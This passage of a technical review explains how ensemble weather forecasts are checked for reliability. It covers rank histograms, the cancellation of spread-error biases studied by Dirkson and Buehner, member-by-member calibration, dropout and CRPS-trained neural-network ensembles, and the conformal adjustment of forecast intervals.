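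Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, shows that the usual chi-square test can reject a reliable ensemble when the data are serially dependent. In a simple simulated process, each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a random step. A seven-member ensemble is drawn from the correct forecast distribution, so it is reliable by construction. Over 100 forecasts made ten steps ahead, the chi-square test gave a p-value (the probability of departures at least this large if the forecasts are reliable) of 0.0019. A test that allows for the dependence gave 0.72.

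That test relies on the fact that a reliable forecast's rank can't depend on the ranks of cases whose outcomes were already known when the forecast was issued. For forecasts issued L days ahead, the ranks of cases at least L days apart are therefore independent, so the ordinary test is valid for one-day forecasts. For longer forecasts, Bröcker uses the record to estimate the correlations between ranks less than L days apart and adjusts the test for them. This adjustment also assumes that the ranks behave the same way throughout the record.

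Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue extend the test to stratified histograms. Estimating all the correlations isn't practical, because three groups of days with a 50-member ensemble would require more than 11,000. They therefore test each histogram only for a few patterns, such as a slope and a U. This test misses other departures from flatness but is less likely to reject a reliable ensemble by mistake.

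A verifier who judges the histogram by eye can plot the sampling variability of each bar. Marzban and colleagues show a reliable ensemble whose histogram, from 1,000 time steps, has a clear slope that suggests bias. When they repeat the simulation 20 times and draw a box for the range of each bar, the boxes are consistent with a flat histogram. Real forecasts cannot be repeated, so the team resamples the record in blocks of about three months, which preserves the correlations within each block.

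Dependence among PIT values can also show a fault in the forecasts even when the histogram is flat. Gneiting and colleagues point out that the PIT values of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead should be independent when they are k or more steps apart. If they are still correlated that far apart, the forecaster is repeating errors that earlier outcomes had already revealed.

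## When spread equals error and the ensemble is still wrong

The unfocused forecaster's spread matched its error only because its faults cancelled. Arlan Dirkson and Mark Buehner of Environment and Climate Change Canada show in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that the same cancellation can happen in any ensemble. The members can vary far too much or far too little from day to day while spread equals error and the rank histogram is flat. An ensemble with less spread than error may even need its spread reduced.

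### Where the gap between spread and error comes from

For one place and one lead time over many days, let Vx be the variance of a single member's forecasts, Vy the variance of the truth, Cxx the covariance between two members, and Cxy the covariance between a member and the truth. Vx measures how much one member varies from day to day, whereas the spread measures how much the members differ on the same day.

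Exchangeability "up to second order" (for averages, variances and covariances only) means that the long-run averages are equal, that Vx = Vy and that Cxx = Cxy. When the variances are equal, the third condition is equivalent to r = R, where r = Cxx/Vx is the correlation between two members and R = Cxy/√(Vx·Vy) is the correlation between a member and the truth.

The gap between spread and error follows in four steps.

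1. Two members have Cxx in common, and only the rest of their variance separates them. The average ensemble variance is therefore Vx − Cxx, which is the same as (1 − r)Vx.
2. The mean of M members has a variance of Cxx + (Vx − Cxx)/M, and its covariance with the truth is Cxy.
3. The mean squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore bias² + Cxx + (Vx − Cxx)/M + Vy − 2Cxy.
4. In a perfect ensemble this error would equal (1 + 1/M)(Vx − Cxx). Subtracting the actual error from that value removes every term containing M and leaves

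gap = −bias² + (Vx − Vy) − 2(Cxx − Cxy)

A positive gap means more spread than error. A perfect ensemble has a gap of zero because all three terms are zero, but nonzero terms can also cancel. For the unfocused forecaster, Vx is 2.5, Vy is 2, Cxx is 1.25 and Cxy is 1, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The reliability budget removes the bias term, but the other two can still cancel.

Johnson and Bowler had already stated in 2009 that equal spread and error are not enough. According to Marzban and colleagues, the 2009 paper also required the forecasts to have the same long-run variance as the observations. This works for unbiased forecasts because, if the first two terms of the equation are zero, the gap can be zero only if Cxx = Cxy.

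### Three ensembles that pass

Dirkson and Buehner simulated three faulty ensembles with 50 members and 100,000 cases each. The members and the truth followed a joint normal distribution, and the truth had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The last two rows of the table follow from the parameters and leave out the small effect of having only 50 members.

| | Cold bias | Members too variable | Members too steady |
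|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the members | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Vx | 1.09 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| Cxx | 0.94 | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| Cxy | 0.94 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| r | 0.86 | 0.825 | 0.83 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average ensemble variance | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Spread equals error in all three. The other diagnostics gave these results:

| | Cold bias | Members too variable | Members too steady |
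|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability budget | Too much spread | Perfect | Perfect |
| Rank histogram | Dome with a slope | Flat | Flat |
| Reliability curve, warmest half | Probabilities too low | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Reliability curve, warmest third | Probabilities too low | Probabilities too high | Probabilities too low |
| Reliability curve, warmest 5% | Probabilities too low | Probabilities far too high | Probabilities far too low |

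Developers could create the first ensemble by widening the spread to make up for a bias, and most verifiers would catch it. The other two are harder to catch because their faults show up only in the reliability curves.

When the members are too variable, their average exaggerates every departure from normal. On a day when the ensemble mean is 1.8, the truth averages 1.8 × Cxy/Cxx = 0.98. The ensemble's spread is 0.84, so the truth lies about one spread below the ensemble mean, near the 16th percentile. When the ensemble mean is −1.8, the truth lies near the 84th. On days close to normal, the truth almost always falls in the middle of the ensemble because it scatters by only 0.13 around its expected value. Over these three kinds of day together, the truth falls in every rank equally often. When the members are too steady, the pattern reverses, and on unusual days the truth falls among the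 most extreme members.

The rank of the truth depends only on the differences between the truth and the members. If the truth and the members are jointly normal and there is no bias, these differences have the same distribution as in a perfect ensemble whenever spread equals error, so the rank histogram is flat. In that setting the histogram can't reveal any fault that the comparison of spread and error doesn't.

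Grouping the cases by spread does not help either. *Xaurora* (2026), on a generative weather model, sorts grid points by their spread relative to the map average. But if the terms cancel at every location, every group lies on the diagonal, however much the spread varies between locations.

The fault causes large errors in the probabilities of extremes. The truth exceeds 1.64 on 5% of days, but members with a variance of 4 exceed it 21% of the time, and members with a variance of 0.6 only 1.7% of the time. When a very large version of the too-variable ensemble forecasts a 90% chance of exceeding 1.64, the truth does so only about 11% of the time. The same ensemble is too cautious about whether the day will be warmer than normal. When it forecasts a 69% chance, the day is warmer than normal 95% of the time.

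Dirkson and Buehner then fixed R at 0.8 and varied the members' standard deviation from a quarter of the truth's to four times it, and r − R from −0.15 to 0.15. Spread matched error along a curve of combinations, only one of which was a reliable ensemble. The rank histogram was also flat along this curve, and the reliability component of the CRPS was close to zero there.

An attributes diagram can also miss the fault if the verifier picks the wrong event. When r = R, the probability of a warmer-than-normal day is reliable no matter how wrong the variance is, because multiplying all the members' departures from normal by the same positive number doesn't change their sign. The curves for the warmest third and the warmest 5% were reliable only when the variance was also right.

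### When adding spread is the wrong repair

In this example, the members have a standard deviation of 2, the truth has a standard deviation of 1, and r = R = 0.9. The average ensemble variance is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the mean squared error is 1 + 3.6 − 3.6 = 1.0. The rank histogram is U-shaped, and by the usual reading the ensemble has too little spread.

But the truth averages only half the ensemble mean. When the ensemble mean is 2, for example, the truth averages 1. This exaggeration contributes 0.9 to the mean squared error, and the natural scatter of the truth contributes the other 0.1. The ensemble variance of 0.4 is therefore four times what it should be. Halving every member's departure from normal corrects both faults, and the average ensemble variance and the mean squared error both become 0.1.

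A developer who trusted the usual reading would increase the spread instead. Adding independent random noise with a variance of 0.6 to every member raises the average ensemble variance to 1.0, which matches the error.

| | Original | Noise added | Departures halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vx (the truth has 1) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Average ensemble variance | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
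| Mean squared error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rank histogram | U | Flat | Flat |
| Average probability of the warmest 5% | 21% | 22% | 5% |
| CRPS | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The values are for a very large ensemble. The noise makes the members' climate less realistic and weakens their correlation with the truth. It also makes previously reliable forecasts less reliable. Before the noise is added, days forecast to have a 69% chance of being warmer than normal are warmer than normal 69% of the time. Afterwards, days with the same forecast are warmer than normal 79% of the time. The Brier score for that event rises from 0.072 to 0.076.

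The noise improves the CRPS slightly, but only to 0.56, which is also the score of a forecaster who issues climatology every day. The developer's ensemble would pass both tests with this score, although a simple rescaling would have reduced the CRPS by more than two-thirds.

Marzban and colleagues used this example in 2011 to show how correlation changes the meaning of a rank histogram. Let r be the correlation between members and R their correlation with the truth. When both are zero, too much variance produces a dome, but when both are 0.9, it mostly produces a U. With a standard deviation of 2 and r = R, the mean squared error is always 1, while the average ensemble variance is 4(1 − r). As the correlations fall with lead time, the ensemble therefore looks underdispersive at first, perfect when r reaches 0.75, and overdispersive after that. At every stage, the remedy is to halve the members'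 departures from normal.

Daniel Wilks, who analysed the same case in 2011, recognized that the members were too extreme but still called the ensemble underdispersive. Dirkson and Buehner reject the label because calibrating the ensemble reduces its spread. The disagreement is partly about words, because the spread is too small for the error the ensemble currently makes but too large for the error it would make after correction. A developer deciding what to change needs the second comparison.

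The fault is a kind of conditional bias, which *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* had already identified as a possible cause of a U-shaped rank histogram. *Bayesian model averaging's problematic treatment of extreme weather* (Bishop and Shanley, 2008) traced a similar error to methods that place a probability distribution around each ensemble member. These methods add random perturbations to forecasts that may already have a realistic climate. Suppose a single forecast has a variance of 1, like the truth, and a correlation of 0.9 with it. The forecast's mean squared error is 0.2, so adding noise with a variance of 0.2 makes spread equal error. But this raises the total variance to 1.2, so an event with a true frequency of 1% gets an average probability of 1.7%. According to Dirkson and Buehner, Bishop and Shanley also produced a flat rank histogram from forecasts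 with too much long-run variance, and revealed the fault by separating days with extreme ensemble means from the rest.

### How calibration changes the spread

To see how often the usual reading gives the wrong direction, Dirkson and Buehner used member-by-member calibration. This method corrects each member's departure from normal by rescaling the ensemble mean and the member's distance from it separately:

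corrected member = α × ensemble mean + β × (member − ensemble mean)

For a very large unbiased ensemble, α = Cxy/Cxx, which removes any exaggeration in the mean. The corrected mean leaves a variance of Vy − Cxy²/Cxx unexplained. Dividing this by the current ensemble variance, Vx − Cxx, gives β², the squared factor for the spread.

For the too-variable ensemble, α is 0.55 and β is 0.16, so the spread falls from 0.84 to 0.13. For the too-steady ensemble, α is 1.40 and β is 0.47, so the spread falls from 0.32 to 0.15. Both ensembles had spread equal to error, but once their means are corrected, each needs less than half its original spread.

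The team repeated the comparison at high, moderate and low predictability, with the members' standard deviation ranging from one-eighth to eight times the truth's. Whenever the ensemble had more spread than error, calibration reduced the spread, as the label "overdispersive" implies. When it had less spread than error, calibration sometimes increased the spread and sometimes reduced it. An increase was certain only if the members either had the right long-run variance or varied too little and resembled one another more than they resembled the truth.

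Asch and colleagues say the usual reading holds only if the forecast has little bias. The ensemble with doubled departures has no overall bias, but the reading still fails for it. The exaggeration in that ensemble's mean is an example of the shared error that Gallant and Wilson describe.

Member-by-member calibration avoids this problem by enforcing two constraints. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2013), in *Reliable probabilities through statistical post-processing of ensemble predictions*, require the forecasts to have the same total variability as the observations, and the observations to scatter around the ensemble mean as much as the members do. Roberts and Leutbecher call these constraints "climatological reliability" and "ensemble variance reliability". According to ECMWF, the Belgian meteorological service chose the method to correct forecasts of minimum and maximum temperature and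 wind gusts.

The older formulas are exact only for an ensemble with infinitely many members. For a perfect ten-member ensemble with r = R = 0.5, they would shrink the mean by 9% and widen the members' distances from the mean by 4%, although the ensemble needs no correction. Roberts and Leutbecher derived versions that leave such an ensemble unchanged. These versions also let a forecasting centre estimate the correction from ten-member reforecasts and apply it to a 50-member forecast.

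This small error can look like an improvement in the adjusted CRPS, which developers often use to estimate the score an ensemble would get with unlimited members. In the ten-member example, the unnecessary correction lowers the adjusted CRPS from 0.399 to 0.396 but makes the spread 5% too large for the error. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains that calibrated members depend on one another through the ensemble mean, and that this dependence can allow a correction to lower the score while making the ensemble less reliable. The paper therefore checks the ratio of the members' total variance to that of the observations, and the ratio of spread to error.

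### Five-day temperatures over the southeastern United States

Dirkson and Buehner looked for the cancellation in Canada's operational Global Ensemble Prediction System, which has 20 members on a grid of about 25 kilometres. They studied five-day forecasts of temperature over North America from 12 July to 12 September at 925 hPa, less than a kilometre above sea level. They treated the analysis from the centre's single high-resolution forecast system as the truth, and chose a five-day lead time so that analysis errors would be small compared with forecast errors.

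In a large area of the southeastern United States, the members usually varied substantially more than the analysis. But the variance bias was about equal to twice the covariance bias, so the reliability budget was not significantly different from zero. A verifier relying on the budget would have concluded that the spread was almost perfect.

The forecasts there were also too warm, which made the rank histogram slope. Removing the average bias at each grid point made the histogram roughly flat, but the reliability diagram still showed that the ensemble overstated the chance of temperatures in the warmest 5% and was overconfident in its probabilities for the warmest half and warmest third. The members correlated more strongly with one another than with the analysis, the opposite of the pattern in the three simulated ensembles.

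Variance and covariance biases had similar patterns across the map, and in other regions, at other levels and for other variables. Dirkson and Buehner suggest that the members' common starting point may explain this, because members that still largely agree have a covariance close to their variance. A simple calculation supports this. If r = R = 0.9 and every member exaggerates departures from normal by 10%, the variance bias is 0.21 and twice the covariance bias is 0.198. These differ by only 0.012 of the truth's variance, so the budget would look almost blank on a map scaled by that variance. Any model that slightly exaggerates departures from normal would produce this near-cancellation at lead times when predictability is high.

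The case shows that the cancellation can occur in an operational system, but not how common it is, because it covers only one system over two months of one summer. In a record this short, there may be a real gap even if the budget isn't significantly different from zero.

### Checking the three conditions separately

Dirkson and Buehner propose measuring the three conditions directly at each location and lead time. Their mean-variance-predictability check consists of the mean bias, the variance bias Vx − Vy, and the predictability bias r − R.

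| Ensemble | Gap between spread and error | Mean bias | Variance bias | r − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold bias | 0 | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Members too variable | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.075 |
| Members too steady | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Departures doubled | −0.6 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Departures doubled, then noise added | 0 | 0 | 3.60 | −0.06 |
| Departures doubled, then halved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

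The check shows both what is wrong with an ensemble and how to fix it. In the ensemble with doubled departures, only the variance is wrong, so a developer should rescale the members. Adding noise makes the variance worse, and the correlations no longer match.

Johnson and Bowler's pair of variance conditions would also detect all of these unbiased cases. The newer check differs mainly in comparing correlations instead of spread and error, which separates faults in the model's climate from faults in its ability to predict. The marginal calibration plots of Marzban and colleagues test the model's climate more thoroughly because they compare whole distributions.

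Marzban and colleagues also give a real case in which the usual reading of a U-shaped histogram held. They rescaled every member at their 90 US stations to have the same long-run mean and variance as the observations, and all 90 temperature histograms remained U-shaped. With the variance corrected, a U shape suggests that the members are too similar and do need more spread, although observation errors could also contribute.

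Observation error also affects the new check. Suppose a perfect ensemble has r = R = 0.9 and the thermometer's errors have a variance of 0.36. The readings then have a variance of 1.36, so the members' variance seems too low by 0.36. The measured R falls to 0.77, so the members seem to resemble one another too closely. Verifiers can subtract the error variance from the readings' variance, as they do from the mean squared error.

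The check is useful for small ensembles because it uses pairs of members instead of the ensemble mean, so the number of members doesn't bias the covariances. For a perfect ensemble with 20 members and r = 0.3, sampling noise would lower the slope of the truth against the ensemble mean to 0.90.

An ensemble can meet all three conditions and still be uncalibrated. The conditions are sufficient if the distributions are normal, but rain and wind are skewed, and two distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different chances of a flood. The conditions also don't test whether the spread varies correctly. If the true spread is 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half, an ensemble with a constant spread of 2.24 °C can satisfy all three exactly. The check also relies on the faults being constant, so a variance that is too large in July and too small in September could average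 out within one record.

Dirkson and Buehner plan to use the check to improve the Canadian ensemble, and to learn which ways of adding spread improve the ensemble on all three conditions instead of only making spread equal error. They also hope to extend the check beyond means, variances and correlations, and to compare physics-based ensembles with AI-driven ones.

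## What the diagrams show about neural-network ensembles

Developers decide how a neural network produces its spread by choosing the source of randomness and the score that training minimizes. Haynes and colleagues built four versions of one network that produced spread in different ways. The versions' average predictions were about equally accurate, but one version had less than a fifth of the spread it needed.

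### The dewpoint experiment

The network estimates dewpoint, a measure of the moisture in the air, at 256 heights above a location. Forecasters use these profiles to judge thunderstorm risk, but weather balloons measure them at only a few places and times. The network starts from a weather model's first guess and adds satellite data. Haynes and colleagues compared its estimates with balloon measurements over the central United States from January 2017 to August 2020. They used 75% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 15% for testing.

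The four versions differ in how they express uncertainty:

- The normal version outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each height.
- The SHASH version outputs the parameters of a more flexible distribution, which can be lopsided or have heavy tails.
- The CRPS version outputs 60 values for each height, and training minimizes their CRPS.
- The dropout version switches off a random 10% of the network's units on each run, and 60 runs make an ensemble. Training minimizes the squared error.

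| | Normal | SHASH | CRPS | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean (°C) | 4.97 | 5.16 | 4.89 | 4.92 |
| Skill of the mean | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spread-skill ratio (SSRAT) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| SSREL (°C) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 4.09 |
| Discard improvement (°C) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| PIT deviation (PITD) | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.142 |
| CRPS (°C) | 2.52 | 2.62 | 2.38 | 3.07 |

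The attributes diagram could not distinguish the four versions, because it uses only the mean prediction. All four curves nearly followed the diagonal. The SHASH version departed from it most, with its lowest predictions about 2 °C too low.

The spread-skill diagram showed that the dropout version's spread was too small, rarely exceeding 3 °C although its typical error was almost 5 °C. The other three curves followed the diagonal up to a spread of about 8 °C, a range that covers the vast majority of cases. Above that, the spread was larger than the error, most of all in the CRPS version.

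The dropout version's PIT histogram was U-shaped. If the errors are normal and the spread is always 17% of their typical size, about 41% of outcomes fall in each outer tenth of the forecast distribution. The CRPS version's histogram had a small hump at the left edge, which means its predictions were slightly too moist. No other diagram showed this fault.

In the discard test, removing the cases with the largest spread lowered the dropout version's error at every step, as it did for the other versions, but by only about a quarter as much. The dropout spread therefore contained some information about which predictions to trust, even though its size was wrong.

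The normal version's PIT histogram had a slight dome, the usual sign of too much spread, but its SSRAT of 0.91 suggests too little. This apparent conflict may arise because SSRAT averages standard deviations instead of variances. If the standard deviation of the spreads were 46% of their average, a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an SSRAT of 0.91. That much variation is plausible here, since the predicted uncertainty was smallest near the ground and largest several kilometres up. A few very large errors could also produce both results, because they raise the root-mean-square error while most outcomes still fall near the middle of the forecast.

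Pooling the heights also makes the skill and the spread-skill curve look better than they might at a single height. An error of 4.92 °C and a skill of 0.98 imply that the observed dewpoints have a standard deviation of about 35 °C. Most of that must be the difference between moist air near the ground and very dry air aloft, so much of the skill comes from knowing the height. The spread-skill curve would slope upwards even if the spread were fixed at each height and so could not distinguish a difficult day from an easy one.

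### Why dropout failed, and what changed

Haynes and colleagues attributed the result of the 2023 experiment to the training score rather than to dropout, and later results support this explanation.

Squared error discourages spread. Averaged over the random dropout patterns, the squared error of a single run is

(mean of the runs − outcome)² + variance of the runs

Training can reduce the second term only by making the runs agree, so it penalizes all spread. Some spread remains because the network can't fully cancel the effect of randomly dropping units, but nothing makes the amount of spread match the size of the errors.

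The CRPS rewards the right amount of spread. With two runs x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the version that corrects for ensemble size is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

With two runs, the score equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer run, or 0 if the outcome falls between them. If the outcome is 12 °C, two runs of 10 °C score 2, while runs of 10 and 13 °C score 0. Too much spread worsens the average score because each run gets its own random pattern, so widely scattered runs often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it.

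*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) applied this to a global weather model. Cheon first trained a network on root-mean-square error, then continued with the CRPS of two dropout runs. The ensemble pools 17 dropout runs from each of three networks. Its spread-skill ratio averaged 0.99, compared with 0.17 for the dewpoint network. The two networks were trained for different tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that dropout can produce enough spread.

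With two runs, the corrected CRPS is 0 whenever one run equals the outcome, however far away the other is. *FourCastNet 3* reports that this occasionally made early training unstable, so training began with the uncorrected CRPS and 16 members and switched to the corrected version later.

### Weather ensembles of 2025 and 2026

Four recent systems show the range of results. FourCastNet 3 and Sonny-ENS are global models that start from a finished analysis of the atmosphere. FourCastNet 3 feeds random noise into its network at each step. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) describes a regional model for the United States that learned from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model. The model generates each ensemble member by turning a different field of random noise into a forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues,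 2026) describes a system that starts from raw observations. Its encoder turns the observations into a starting state with added noise, and a second part runs the forecast with dropout.

The table gives the spread-skill ratios. ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which most developers use as the truth.

| System | Members | Compared with | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny-ENS | 51 | ERA5, 2020 and 2022 | 0.99 in each year, days 1–10 |
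| FourCastNet 3 | 50 | ERA5, 2020 | Near 1, with the departures described below |
| HRRRCast | 3 to 10 | HRRR analysis, 2024 | About 0.6 |
| End-to-end system, starting state | 7 | ERA5, 2018 | 0.43 to 0.68, average 0.60 |
| End-to-end system, forecasts | 49 | ERA5, 2018 | 1.03 at day 1, 0.93 at day 10, average 0.96 |
| End-to-end system, forecasts | 49 | Weather stations, 2018 | 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature, 0.80 to 0.97 for wind |
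| ECMWF physics-based ensemble | 50 | ERA5, 2018 | 1.24 at day 1, later just above 1 |

HRRRCast has too little spread whichever formula is used for the spread-skill ratio. Even with the least favourable formula, a perfect three-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.71, so the small ensemble alone can't explain HRRRCast's 0.6. The main text calls the spread "adequate", and only the appendix gives the ratio. Abdi and colleagues plan to vary the starting states and add noise during each forecast. Whether that is the right fix depends on whether the members vary from day to day as much as the real weather, which can't be determined from the ratio.

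FourCastNet 3 had slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours, too little from then until about 200 hours, and about the right amount after that. The rank histograms show the same pattern. The published text also mentions "initial underdispersion" relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which is consistent with the early excess if the physics-based ensemble had an even larger one. The physics-based ensemble's ratio of 1.24 in the 2018 comparison suggests that it did. In the same tests, Google DeepMind's GenCast had too much spread at most lead times.

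The rank histograms for FourCastNet 3 were also slightly lopsided for temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces). The developers took this as a sign of bias and mapped the average error to check. They found a slight cold bias at 850 hPa and geopotential that was too low near the equator. In a spread-skill ratio, these biases would have looked like missing spread.

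### What the average ratios leave out

Cheon judges the spread by average ratios alone, as do Abdi and colleagues. *FourCastNet 3* adds global rank histograms. Almeida and colleagues add histograms for weather stations and a map of the ratio at each station.

An ensemble can have a spread-skill ratio close to 1 and still forecast poorly. At day 1 the end-to-end system had a ratio of 1.03, compared with 1.24 for the physics-based ensemble, but its CRPS was 71% higher (worse). Its spread matched its errors, but both were large. By day 10 the gap in CRPS had narrowed to between 9% and 17%. Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than the physics-based ensemble on 96% of the combinations of variable and lead time in 2022, and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind ensemble, had a CRPS 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS.

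Errors in one source of spread can also make up for errors in another. Almeida and colleagues can separate the two sources because their system combines seven noise patterns in the encoder with seven dropout patterns for each. At day 1, the encoder alone gives a spread-skill ratio of 0.37 and dropout alone gives 0.97. Variances add, so together they give √(0.37² + 0.97²) = 1.04, which matches the measured 1.03 to within rounding.

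The starting state has much too little spread, and dropout appears to make up the difference. To test this, Almeida and colleagues trained the forecasting part on starting states without noise. Dropout then produced less spread, and the encoder's share of the variance at day 1 rose from 14% to 25%. The original system had learned to add spread in the forecast to cover uncertainty from the observations.

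This may matter when observations are missing. Withholding data from IASI, a satellite instrument that was the system's most influential source, raised the encoder's variance by 66% to 84% over the first four days but changed the total variance by only −3% to +4%. If the forecasts became noticeably less accurate without the data, users could hardly have detected it from the overall spread.

The dataset used as truth also affects the ratio. Sonny-ENS starts from ERA5 and Cheon also verifies it against ERA5, so its starting state has no error relative to the truth. A forecaster would have to start it from an analysis available at the time. When Cheon did this with a smaller version, the CRPS rose by between 8.8% and 13.9% at day 1, but the effect was under 1.5% by day 10. The dropout was not trained to cover this extra error, so the ratio at day 1 would probably fall below 1.

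An average ratio can't show whether the spread varies correctly from day to day. Cheon does offer evidence that the spread follows the physics of the atmosphere. The dropout adds the most uncertainty in the tropics, but the spread then grows fastest in the midlatitude storm tracks. The map of its growth over three days correlates at 0.91 with the map of a standard measure of how quickly storms can develop. These maps are averages over 121 starting times, so they show that the spread grows in the right places, but not that errors at a given place were larger on days when the spread there was larger.

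### Coverage and conformal adjustment

Asch and colleagues tested GenCast, NeuralGCM and the first version of ECMWF's AIFS ENS by counting how often the outcome fell inside the forecast's 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the members. The forecasts covered temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024, mainly five days ahead. In most cases the intervals contained the outcome less than 90% of the time, so they were too narrow. The FourCastNet 3 comparison found excess spread in GenCast, but both findings can be true because Asch and colleagues used the operational version, different years and only conditions near the surface.

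Some of the shortfall would occur even with perfect ensembles. Asch and colleagues ran AIFS ENS with 25 members and found the percentiles by interpolating between members. Under the usual rule, the 5th percentile of 25 members lies a fifth of the way from the second-lowest member to the third-lowest. If the ensemble is perfect, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 gaps below, between and above the members, so it falls below the 5th percentile in about 2.2/26 = 8.5% of cases, not 5%. It falls above the 95th percentile equally often, so the interval between the two covers only about 83% of outcomes. With 51 to 56 members, as in the other two ensembles, coverage would be about 87%.

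To correct the intervals, Asch and colleagues used conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that guarantee coverage without assuming any shape for the distribution. The online version learns as it goes:

1. Widen the interval by an amount c on each side. If c is negative, this narrows it.
2. When the outcome is known, increase c by 0.9η if the interval missed it, or reduce c by 0.1η if it didn't. The step size η controls how fast the correction responds.
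3. Use the new c for the next forecast.

One miss therefore balances nine successes, which holds the miss rate at 10%. If η is 0.5 °C, a miss widens the interval by 0.45 °C on each side and a success narrows it by 0.05 °C on each side. After T forecasts, the miss rate differs from 10% by the total change in c divided by ηT, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the record grows. In practice, Asch and colleagues adjusted the percentile instead of the temperature, so that one step size would suit every climate.

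With the correction, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target after a few days and within a tenth of a point after about a month. The CRPS barely changed, and the spread-skill ratio generally improved. Coverage was also closer to the target than with a standard method that fits a distribution to the ensemble's mean and variance.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. It holds for any starting intervals, including useless ones, because enough widening always produces the right coverage. Like a flat PIT histogram, it is compatible with intervals that are too wide on some days and too narrow on others. The method corrects only the width of the interval, not its centre, and it treats each place and variable separately, so it doesn't preserve the relationships between them.

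Asch and colleagues also found that coverage was worse everywhere on days when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile of climatology. They take this as a sign that the models misrepresent extremes, but a perfect forecaster would show the same pattern, because selecting days by their outcome tends to pick days on which the forecast was too low. In the earlier simulation of four forecasters, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals cover only about 60% of the outcomes above the 95th percentile. The models may well be poor at extremes, but this test can't show that without comparing them with a perfect ensemble.

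### Why calibrated classifiers lie above the diagonal

Some networks forecast whether an event will happen. Each member then gives a probability instead of a temperature, and the spread is the standard deviation of those probabilities. Haynes and colleagues apply the spread-skill diagram to these classifiers in the same way as to other forecasts, but the diagonal is no longer the target.

Let the members' probabilities be pₘ, with mean p̄ and variance s² (with the number of members as the divisor). If p̄ is calibrated, the event happens with probability p̄, so the mean squared error of p̄ is

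p̄(1 − p̄)² + (1 − p̄)p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄)

The members' variance is the average of pₘ² minus p̄². Subtracting it from p̄(1 − p̄) leaves the average of pₘ minus the average of pₘ², so

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + s²

The left side is the squared error. On the right, s² measures how much the members disagree about the probability. The other term is the uncertainty within each member's own forecast, which is zero only if every forecast is 0% or 100%. Otherwise, a calibrated classifier's error is larger than its spread, so its point lies above the diagonal.

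Three calibrated ensembles with a mean probability of 30% show how large the gap can be.

| Members' probabilities | Spread | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All 30% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Half 20%, half 40% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 30% of members say 100%, the rest 0% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On the diagram, the first two ensembles look badly overconfident, although their probabilities are exactly right. Physics-based ensembles avoid the problem because a storm either occurs in a member or doesn't, as in the third row.

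Verifiers could replace each classifier member's probability with a yes or no drawn from that probability. The spread would then match the error for a calibrated classifier, apart from the usual effect of ensemble size. But the spread-skill diagram would test only whether p̄ is calibrated, which the attributes diagram already does.

### The thunderstorm experiment reconsidered

Haynes and colleagues trained networks to predict thunderstorms an hour ahead around Taiwan from satellite images. Storms occur in 0.75% of the pixels. Some networks used dropout with 100 ensemble members, and others used quantile regression, which estimates percentiles directly. The spread-skill curve for their best dropout network lay above the diagonal at every spread, and so did the curves for all 125 versions they trained. They conclude that dropout is overconfident. All 90 quantile networks were underconfident.

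The dropout curve's position above the diagonal does not prove that the network is overconfident. Its spread rarely exceeded 0.04. When a calibrated network gives a 10% chance of a storm, its root-mean-square error is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30, so a spread of 0.04 would put even that network's point far above the diagonal. The diagram would therefore look much the same whether or not the dropout network was overconfident, though the dewpoint experiment suggests it may be.

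The quantile network's best version followed the diagonal closely up to a spread of 0.06 and fell below it in the remaining 23% of cases. It has an advantage on this diagram because quantile regression estimates percentiles of the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so its spread can include the uncertainty that dropout members leave out. A point below the diagonal suggests that the stated probabilities are too high, since for a rare event the error can be smaller than √(p̄(1 − p̄)) only if the event is rarer than stated. A case study of a tropical depression fits this, because the network's 97.5th percentile was about 100% at every pixel, including those without storms. It also fits that Haynes and colleagues trained the network with a score that deliberately favours catching storms. The conclusion is tentative because they calculated the spread with a formula for normal distributions, which suits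 these percentiles badly.

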